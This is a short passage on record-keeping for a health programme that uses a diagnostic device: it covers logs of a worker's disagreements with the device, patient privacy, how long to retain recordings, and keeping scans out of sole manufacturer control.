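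Good records also carry a risk for the worker, because a log of her disagreements with the device could be used against her as well as in her defence. She should know who can read it and for what purpose. The programme must also protect the patient's privacy, which may require it to delete recordings after a fixed period, but it should keep them long enough for a family to complain. It should also keep its own copy of the scan, because if the only copy is in the manufacturer's cloud, a party that may be at fault controls the main evidence.
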